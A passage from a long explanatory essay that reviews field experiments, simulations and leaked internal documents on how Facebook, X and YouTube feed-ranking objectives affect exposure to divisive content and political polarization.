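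One likely reason is that politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. For the median user, 6.9 percent of posts were about politics and 6.7 percent were news. People also hear about politics from television and friends. Nyhan and colleagues add that minds may be especially hard to change during a bitterly fought election. They also warn that showing people more of their own side might polarize them, even if showing them less does not depolarize them. For ethical reasons, they did not test the effect of showing people more.

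### Did Meta's emergency measures distort the comparison?

Around the start of November 2020, partway through the experiments, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking. University College Dublin, where one of the critics now works, describes them as "break glass" measures meant to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper on chronological feeds.

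Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (26 September 2024, according to Jackson 2024) that the emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group, which was still using Facebook's ranker, so readers could draw the wrong conclusion about how the ranker normally behaves. Courthouse News reports their estimate that the measures cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 percent.

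A cut of that size could reverse a comparison. Suppose people see 100 misleading posts a month with the ordinary ranker and 90 with a chronological feed. If emergency measures reduce the ranker's figure to 76, the chronological feed goes from looking better by 10 to looking worse by 14, although it hasn't changed. The real figures may be quite different, and the measures covered only part of the study, but an experiment run in those weeks can't establish that Facebook's ordinary ranker protects people from misinformation.

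Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that comparing against a different ranking system might have changed the results. But readers could not have known from this that Meta had altered the ranking during the study.

The objection weakens the findings about what people saw more than the findings about what they thought. The null result for attitudes still stands, though for part of the time the ranker being tested was cleaner than usual. The objection applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources because both of its groups kept the ranker, so the emergency measures presumably affected both.

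The emergency measures were also a form of oversight. Meta's staff expected a problem and changed the ranking to contain it, while leaving the learning system on. So for several weeks the study compared a chronological feed with a ranker that people were watching unusually closely.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

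Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching in both directions. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who began on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
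| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Affective polarization did not change with either switch. On a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, the effect was −0.004 standard deviations for switching the algorithm on and 0.002 for switching it off.

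Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Political activists also had a larger share of the ranked feed, while news organisations had a smaller share, at 11.3 percent compared with 26.7 percent of the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on came across conservative activists and began to follow them, while those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had.

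Suppose someone follows 20 accounts, none run by activists, and over several months the ranker shows her 5 activists' accounts, which she decides to follow. If every account posts equally often, a fifth of the posts in her chronological feed will come from activists after she turns the ranker off. Someone who had never used the ranker would see none. In the experiment, people who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks would have seen 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts on their chronological feeds than people who had used only the chronological feed.

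This changes how we should read the null results from Meta. Guess and colleagues removed the ranker for people who had been using it, as in the right-hand column of the table. If Gauthier and colleagues had run only that half of their experiment, they too would have found no political effect, and would probably have concluded that X's algorithm doesn't influence opinions. Removing a ranker can reveal effects that disappear within a few weeks, but not effects that persist after the ranker is gone.

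The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that make them react differently to the ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not account for the asymmetry, but they could not rule out unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control. The estimates for switching the algorithm on are also imprecise because they rest on only 1,206 people. The true effect on policy priorities, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The shifts seem to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

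Studies in which people stop using a platform entirely fit the same explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one that found less political polarization among people who deactivated Facebook in 2018. People who leave Facebook stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, while people who switch to a chronological feed still see them. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered net votes for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold set in advance.

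Whether the shift on X was harmful is debatable. There was no sign that ranking made partisans more hostile to each other, which is the harm critics usually attribute to it, and a more conservative opinion about inflation or immigration is not a harm. But few people join a social network to have their view of a war changed, and a change of a few percentage points across a whole platform would be hard for any user to notice.

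### Why an effect wouldn't identify the cause

A chronological feed removes both the learning system and the engagement objective, so a change in people's opinions can't show which of the two was responsible.

On X, posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The system may have learned which activists would hold each person's attention, which would be evidence for agency. But any feed that favours popular posts might have had the same effect, even one that simply sorted posts by likes, and then the objective would be to blame. Gauthier and colleagues also write that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. If someone at the company had decided to favour conservative posts, the shift would result from a human decision. Researchers could narrow these possibilities down by keeping the learning system and giving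 it another objective.

A null result is easier to interpret. If agency, the objective or a combination of the two had been keeping people hostile to the other party, hostility should have fallen when both were removed. It didn't fall in three months on Facebook and Instagram, or in seven weeks on X. This counts equally against blaming engagement metrics and blaming autonomous algorithms, at least as explanations of affective polarization over such periods.

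But a null result can also occur when two effects cancel out. Companies build some safeguards into the ranker, such as demoting untrustworthy sources, and a chronological feed loses these too. The Facebook users with chronological feeds saw fewer uncivil posts, which might have calmed them, and more untrustworthy ones, which might have angered them. If the two effects were about equal, average attitudes would not have changed, even though both the ranking and the safeguards mattered.

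### What experiments on individuals miss

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few people and left the rest of the platform the same. During the experiment on like-minded sources, about 11,700 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States had an altered feed. On average, a writer with 10,000 American followers had half a follower in the treated group. No writer would have noticed the change, so none would have written differently because of it.

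If Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed, writers who had learned to provoke replies would gain less from doing so, and some would try something else. Stray and colleagues expect that their own alternative feeds would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would have different incentives and users would influence one another.

The adjustment could also make things worse. A chronological feed puts the most recent post on top, so it rewards people for posting often. Someone who now writes one provocative post a day might write ten. So we can't assume that experiments on individuals always understate the benefit of removing a ranker.

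The ranker also continues to affect participants through other people. A friend with an ordinary feed may see an outrageous post because the ranker promoted it, then share it into the participant's chronological feed or bring it up at dinner. This makes the two groups in an experiment more alike, so the difference between them understates the ranker's effect. Narayanan objects to such tests because harm to an election or a newspaper affects both groups, and that objection applies here too.

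Another limitation, which Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge, is that many participants had used Facebook for years by 2020, and the experiment can't capture what happened to them before it began. They found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago, which is mild evidence against a large cumulative effect. A better test would give new users a chronological feed from their first day, before a ranker had influenced whom they follow.

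### A simulated network without a ranker

A simulation can change the feed for everyone at once. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network with 500 users, each played by a language model. Each user had the age, income, religion and party of a real respondent to an American election survey, and a biography written by the model. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

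The network soon divided along party lines, and only about 8 percent of the links between users connected different political groups. The top tenth of users received 75 to 80 percent of all follows. More partisan users had slightly more followers, although the correlation was only 0.11 on average and close to zero in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm, but their basic model contained a simple one. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers. Selecting posts by popularity is a crude form of engagement ranking, with a fixed rule and no learning.

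Another version of the model, which showed the strangers' posts in chronological order, supports their conclusion better. The table compares the two versions. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when every user or post has the same amount, to 1, when one has everything.

| | Popular posts from strangers | Newest posts from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
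| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Without the popularity rule, attention was spread much more evenly, but the division between parties did not shrink, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary. In this model, a crude objective caused much of the inequality in attention, while the division by party came from users' own choices about whom to follow and what to repost.

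The simulation shows that people who repost and follow in this way could divide a network by party without a learning system to guide them, but not that people do behave this way. Language models may exaggerate how strongly partisans prefer their own side, because they learned about partisans largely from text by or about them. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those could share the same bias. They acknowledge that such models are hard to check against real behaviour and treat their findings as a starting point. They measured who followed and reposted whom, not how users felt about the other party, so their results can't confirm or contradict the null results for affective polarization.

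Simulations like this one are probably more useful for choosing which changes to test on real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several possible changes on simulated users first, because experiments with real users are slow and expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

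## What happens when researchers give a feed a different objective?

Two field experiments kept automated ranking but changed what it favoured, and in both, people's hostility towards the other party fell by about one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. These experiments are a more direct test of the explanation that a badly chosen objective causes the harm than experiments with a chronological feed, which removes the learning system and the engagement objective together.

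Engineers can change a feed's objective by adjusting its weights or by adding a penalty for certain content. In the first section's example, a weight of 5 on comments gave post B a score of 0.29 and post A 0.15. Suppose B is an insult aimed at the other party. Lowering the comment weight to 1 puts A first, but it also demotes every friendly post that starts a conversation. Engineers could instead keep the weights and subtract 0.2 from the score of any post that a classifier labels hostile. B then scores 0.09 and drops below A, while the friendly posts keep their places. Language models have made this practical because they can classify a post by its content while the feed is loading.

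### Ranking by what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied how far engagement diverges from users' wishes. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

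The table shows how the engagement selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisan hostility expressed in tweets | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Readers' feelings towards the other party | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
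| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable proxy for users' preferences on most subjects but a poor one on politics. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users. It similarly describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users say they hold.

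Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see others like them. Each participant had answered this question for roughly twenty tweets, and the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The simulated feed consisted of each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. These contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and partisan hostility than the tweets selected for engagement.

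When the feed ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, they saw fewer tweets from the other party and less hostility towards their own party than under engagement ranking, but about as much hostility towards the other party. Their feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the two rankings. People apparently object to insults mainly when their own side is the target, so a feed that gives them what they ask for could become more one-sided.

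When two tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility towards the other party without showing people more from their own side. That side effect may also depend on which groups researchers look at. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study that defined groups by race or religion, in which ranking by stated preferences made feeds less dominated by the user's own group.

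Nobody used the simulated feed. Its pool had only twenty tweets, and engagement ranking had already chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other party to promote. The simulation also sorted tweets by answers people had already given. A platform would have to predict those answers for posts nobody had rated, and it would have little data to learn from because users rarely state their preferences.

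### Moving hostile posts down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed people's own X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 users completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw.

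The study lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds alone for the first three. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
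| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Plausible range for that effect | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by 2 degrees. But the ranges for both estimated effects are wide and nearly include zero. Oddly, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91 percent reduction. This may be because the inserted posts all agreed with the participant's own politics, whereas the demoted ones could come from either side. The estimates are so imprecise that the match could also be a coincidence.

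The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the study ended. Piccardi and colleagues didn't test how long the change in warmth lasted.

A week of this had an effect, while three months of seeing fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook had none. This may be because the Facebook experiment barely reduced the share of uncivil posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved nearly all of the posts they suspected of causing harm out of sight. They had also recruited only people who saw a reasonable amount of political content. If hostile posts cause the harm, changing which accounts people hear from may be too indirect a way to reduce it.

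The experiment also complicates the usual explanation for why engagement ranking promotes hostility. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore spread hostility mainly by favouring politics. Milli and colleagues did find more hostility in the posts Twitter's algorithm selected than in the chronological feed, though they measured it differently and more than a year earlier.

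### Favouring posts that both parties value

A ranker can promote good posts as well as demote bad ones. "Bridging" rankers favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses this idea in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts.

Stray and colleagues tested a ranker of this kind called Diverse Approval. A language model estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. The post's score was the lower of the two numbers, so one party's enthusiasm couldn't make up for the other's dislike. A post with a 5 for one party and a 1 for the other scored 1, whereas averaging would have given it a 3.

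Diverse Approval was one of five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Researchers judging a competition chose three of them, and Stray and colleagues chose the other two. They randomly assigned each participant to one ranker or a control group, and a browser extension changed the participant's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The table compares each ranker with the control group.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
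|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defied political stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 |
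| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044 | +0.19 |

Only Add News and the ranker that also demoted toxic posts had statistically significant effects on polarization. Every ranker except Uprank Bridging and Add News had a significant effect on time spent on X. Diverse Approval, the purest test of approval across parties, had the smallest effect on polarization and was the only ranker that reduced time on X. But the scores were a language model's guesses about two imaginary readers, and the researchers did not systematically check them against real readers. A ranker based on the recorded reactions of Democrats and Republicans might do better.

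### How solid is the result?

The main analysis, which Stray and colleagues had announced in advance, compared everyone who had a new ranker with the control group. It found that polarization dropped by 0.027 standard deviations. Each ranker had only about 1,400 participants, too few to distinguish an effect that small from chance, but the five together had enough. The estimate for each ranker was also a drop, but the pooled result shows only that this collection of rankers reduced polarization on average, not that every one of them worked.

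Many people dropped out:

- 17,095 installed the extension.
- 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the initial survey, which put them in the final sample.
- 5,700 answered a survey just before the election in November 2024.
- 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025.

People with new rankers and people in the control group answered the later surveys at about the same rate, so the loss of participants probably did not create a false difference between the groups, though it did make the estimates less precise. The results may not apply to people who remove such an extension after a day.

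The index of polarization combines the thermometer gap with how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The gap fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of roughly 40. On its own, that drop is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and the plausible range runs from a drop of 3 degrees to no change. The change in the index is significant, but the index was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many.

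Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but only the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 degrees is the narrowing, in Stray and colleagues' longer study, of the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The gap narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party probably rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

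Participants in the longer study also spent much less time on the altered feeds, averaging less than 9 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, compared with 44 minutes a day on X for those in the X experiment. The effect might be larger for people who use social media heavily on a computer.

The new rankers did not detectably change well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Even Add News, whose designers meant it to inform people, did not improve their knowledge. People with new rankers reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this. Add News reduced polarization the most but also worsened reported experience the most, so a company that judged it only by user satisfaction might reject it.

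### Does a better objective cost engagement?

In the pooled estimates, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, where participants averaged about 3 minutes. If X's ranker already maximized time on the site, any change to it should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes improve its effect on society without losing business. In the shorter experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reshares or time spent.

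The pooled figures for time probably describe the two rankers with "Bridging" in their names rather than all five. On all three platforms, the pooled figures are almost identical to the figures for those two, even though the other three rankers had quite different effects. A simple average of the five effects on X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes. Better objectives can still increase use of X, as some of these rankers did, but Diverse Approval cut time there by about a sixth.

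### When only the scoring rule changes

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) examines how an engagement objective could push people towards extreme material in the first place, which none of the studies above shows. The researchers built a small news site where participants chose one of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five positions between extreme left and extreme right. Participants then said whether they would like or share the article on social media.

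In a first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Each step up the list made people about 9 percent more likely to click an article, so they were roughly twice as likely to click the top article as the bottom one. People tended to choose articles that matched their own politics. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

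These habits can combine into a feedback loop. Suppose ten moderate readers click article C without liking it, while two extreme readers click article D and one of them likes it. If the feed gives one point per click, C leads 10 to 2. If it also gives 100 points per like, D leads 102 to 10. D then moves to the top, where the next moderate reader is more likely to click on it.

A second experiment, with 1,534 people, tested two sets of rules. Under the neutral set, only clicks counted and everyone shared one list. Under the second set, a like or share added 100 points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each had a list based only on their own group's choices. Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often under the second set. On the right-wing list, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

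The experiment changed the reward for likes and the separation of readers at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulations, where separating the readers had the larger effect, especially on the distance between left-wing and right-wing reading. They measured what people read but not what they came to believe. Each combination of topic and rules had only three lists, so a test that treats each list as one observation could not reach significance.

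The ranker had very little agency. It added up points by a fixed formula, without predicting anyone's behaviour or learning a strategy. Changing its rules still moved readers towards extreme articles. This is good evidence that a system doesn't need much agency to amplify extreme material, though a learning system might have amplified it more.

### Objective, oversight or agency?

In both field experiments, the platforms' own rankers had as much agency in the treatment groups as in the control groups. They predicted reactions the same way, and no one approved individual posts, so a drop in agency can't explain the drop in hostility. The results support the view that what a feed promotes affects how people feel about the other party, and that engineers could reduce some of the harm without building a simpler system.

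But none of the experiments varied agency, so they can't show that agency is harmless. In the invented table of harm scores in the third section, improving the objective of a system with high agency removed nearly all the harm, even though most of that harm required both high agency and a bad objective. To separate the effects of agency and objective, researchers would have to test a simple ranker and a learning ranker with each of the same two objectives, then compare all four feeds.

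It is also debatable whether these experiments changed the objective at all. X's ranker still selected posts for engagement, and the extension then reordered them. That could count as a new objective or as oversight, since a second program was checking the first one's output. In the example at the start of this section, subtracting 0.2 inside the ranker gave the same order as demoting the insult afterwards. The orders could differ if the ranker learned from the results. A ranker trained only on engagement would keep selecting insults for the extension to demote, while one trained with the penalty would learn to select fewer.

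### Would a platform-wide change do more?

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its own ranker, partly because writers would have different incentives and users would influence one another. For instance, less polarized users like and share less polarizing material. The researchers' extension also did not work on phones, where people do most of their browsing.

They also argue that the benefit would last. Other attempts to reduce polarization have lowered it by 5.4 degrees on average, but most are one-time interventions whose effects may fade, whereas a platform can run a ranker indefinitely. Users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and most participants had used theirs for at least that long by the last survey.

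Writers might also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming more constructive. They had no reason to try in the experiments, because only a few thousand readers had altered feeds. Stray and colleagues had already run into a mild version of this problem when they planned to reward nuance, but dropped it from the score because the classifier mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used that classifier, people could have ranked higher by writing longer comments.

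A platform would also select high-scoring posts from a far larger pool than the bridging rankers did, since they only reordered batches of about 50. This could surface excellent posts that weren't available in the experiments, but it would also surface more posts that the classifier wrongly scores as excellent.

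## What happened when platforms changed their own objectives?

In January 2018 Facebook changed what its feed rewards, and publishers and political parties soon told the company that the new feed favoured angry posts. Facebook later cut some of the weights it had introduced, and its data scientists then found less misinformation in people's feeds. Changes like these are natural experiments, which researchers can learn from without having arranged them. They reach everyone at once, so they give writers a reason to adapt, which the experiments on individual feeds could not do. But outsiders can't compare the results with a similar group of users who kept the old feed.

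### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that Facebook would give higher rank to posts from friends and family and posts that start conversations, and that people would see less from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. He cited research suggesting that interacting with other people is better for well-being than passively watching videos.

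The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The Wall Street Journal article drew on internal documents. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed such documents to US regulators and Congress, and other news organisations later obtained them.

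Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions" and gave each kind of interaction a number of points. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, for instance one with at least five different words | 30 |

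Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interactions between friends counted in full, a hundred likes from friends gave a post 100 points, while twelve long comments from strangers gave it 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108. So an argument among strangers could score higher than a popular family photo, even though the company had introduced the measure to bring friends and family together.

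Staff worked out the first version in just over a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write after getting extra likes or comments, so the points partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting. The points ignored what a comment said, so a six-word insult earned as much as a six-word condolence. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company tested three versions on some users before launch.

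The change worked by the company's main measures, as the fall in comments slowed and more people used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note that Metz cites, people spent more time looking at their feeds. The two accounts may refer to different measures or periods. Many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 said that their feeds had become worse.

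### What publishers and parties said

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. One BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and articles on animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a business interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

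Facebook's researchers looked into the complaint that November. They found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, as did links to many of the 13 other popular publishers and sites they checked. This is a correlation, and it may well have existed before 2018, but it shows why a publisher who watched the numbers would have learned to provoke people.

Political parties said they did this. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers relayed an estimate from one Polish party's social media team that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These accounts deserve some skepticism, because parties would rather blame Facebook than themselves for their negative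 campaigning. But the parties were admitting to something unattractive, and they gave similar accounts in several countries.

The figures from outside the company are harder to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 percent, but this was over the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angry under any ranking. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that Facebook's change had pushed up articles about abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

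Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) compiled the longest outside record in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, and collected more than 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 from a sample of those sources. About 18 percent of what these users could have seen was political. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2018 change sharply raised this share, mainly because the number of non-political posts fell. If someone's sources produce 18 political posts and 82 others, and the others drop to 42, the political share rises from 18 to 30 percent with no increase in political posts.

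This study measured the posts produced by sources people followed, not the feeds people saw. In 2021 and 2022, posts from followed sources made up only 30 to 40 percent of what people saw on Facebook. The result is therefore better evidence about how the supply of public posts changed than about how the algorithm ranked them.

### Which weights Facebook cut, and with what result

The most disputed weight was for the "angry" reaction. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced it through the leaked documents for the Washington Post. An angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, until Facebook cut its weight to zero that September. The company's data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, but were just as active on Facebook.

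That is about the closest this history comes to testing what happens when a platform changes a weight and leaves the learning system alone. But Facebook changed other weights in the same overhaul, so it isn't a clean test of the angry reaction. Facebook raised the weight of "love" and "sad" from one and a half likes to two, and it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been using to push posts up the feed. The published accounts also don't give the size of the drop in misinformation.

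Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post had singled out anger when all five new reactions started with the same weight. The objection is fair about intent, since nobody at Facebook had decided to reward anger in particular. Angry reactions were also rare. A 2020 document listed 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, the angry reactions came to about 2.1 billion points. Their influence must have come from which posts received them. Facebook's researchers had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims than on other political and health posts.

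Facebook had also changed a less familiar part of the formula that spring. Its ranker predicted both whether a person would comment on a post and how many comments and reshares would follow as the post spread between users, and it moved the post up accordingly. Early tests suggested that reducing this second, "downstream" component for political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook reduced it for those subjects. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But by her account, he would not launch the change if it reduced meaningful social interactions by much, even though staff suspected that this measure was doing the damage.

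Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after the penalty. A cap on scores would have made the penalty effective without changing the objective or the learning system, so weak oversight explains part of what users saw.

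### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of quoting selectively. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) writes that some fixes do more harm than good, and that rejecting a researcher's idea is not the same as ignoring the research. Facebook argued in a staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. The company added that polarizing posts also circulate on messaging apps that don't rank posts.

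These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division, and they fit the null results of the 2020 experiments. They do little to rebut the narrower claim that the 2018 weights rewarded divisive posts. The memo even concedes a version of that claim, saying the change made people more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views.

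Clegg's complaint about selection is harder to dismiss. Haugen chose which documents to copy, and reporters chose which to quote. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the files but left out two parts of a series explaining the new measure because they contained sensitive information. Their list also includes a survey of the "2018 relevance ranking holdout". In the industry, a holdout is a group that a company keeps on an older system, so Facebook may have had the control group that outsiders lack.

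### YouTube's changes in 2012 and 2019

YouTube changed its objective earlier than Facebook did. Until 2012 its recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It then began to favour videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 percent. The drop makes sense if many of the lost clicks had been on videos that disappointed people, but it doesn't establish that viewers were better off. Like clicks, watch time is only a proxy for whether viewers benefit, and a two-hour conspiracy film can score highly on it.

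In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It trained a model to recognise these videos using ratings from human evaluators. By the end of the year the company claimed that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. This figure depends on YouTube's own definition of borderline and excludes subscribers, who did much of the viewing of extreme channels in the browsing study by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues.

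Outsiders could confirm the direction of the change but not its size. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid followed YouTube's suggestions from more than a thousand popular channels and estimated that conspiracy videos had become roughly 40 percent less common among them by early 2020, but they could not see real users' personalised recommendations. The YouTube rabbit-hole studies described earlier used data from after the change, so they have no baseline. The change also did not isolate the effect of the objective, because YouTube kept watch time as a goal and added human judgement about what should not spread, which is at least as much a form of oversight as a new objective.

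### Political content leaves Facebook and returns

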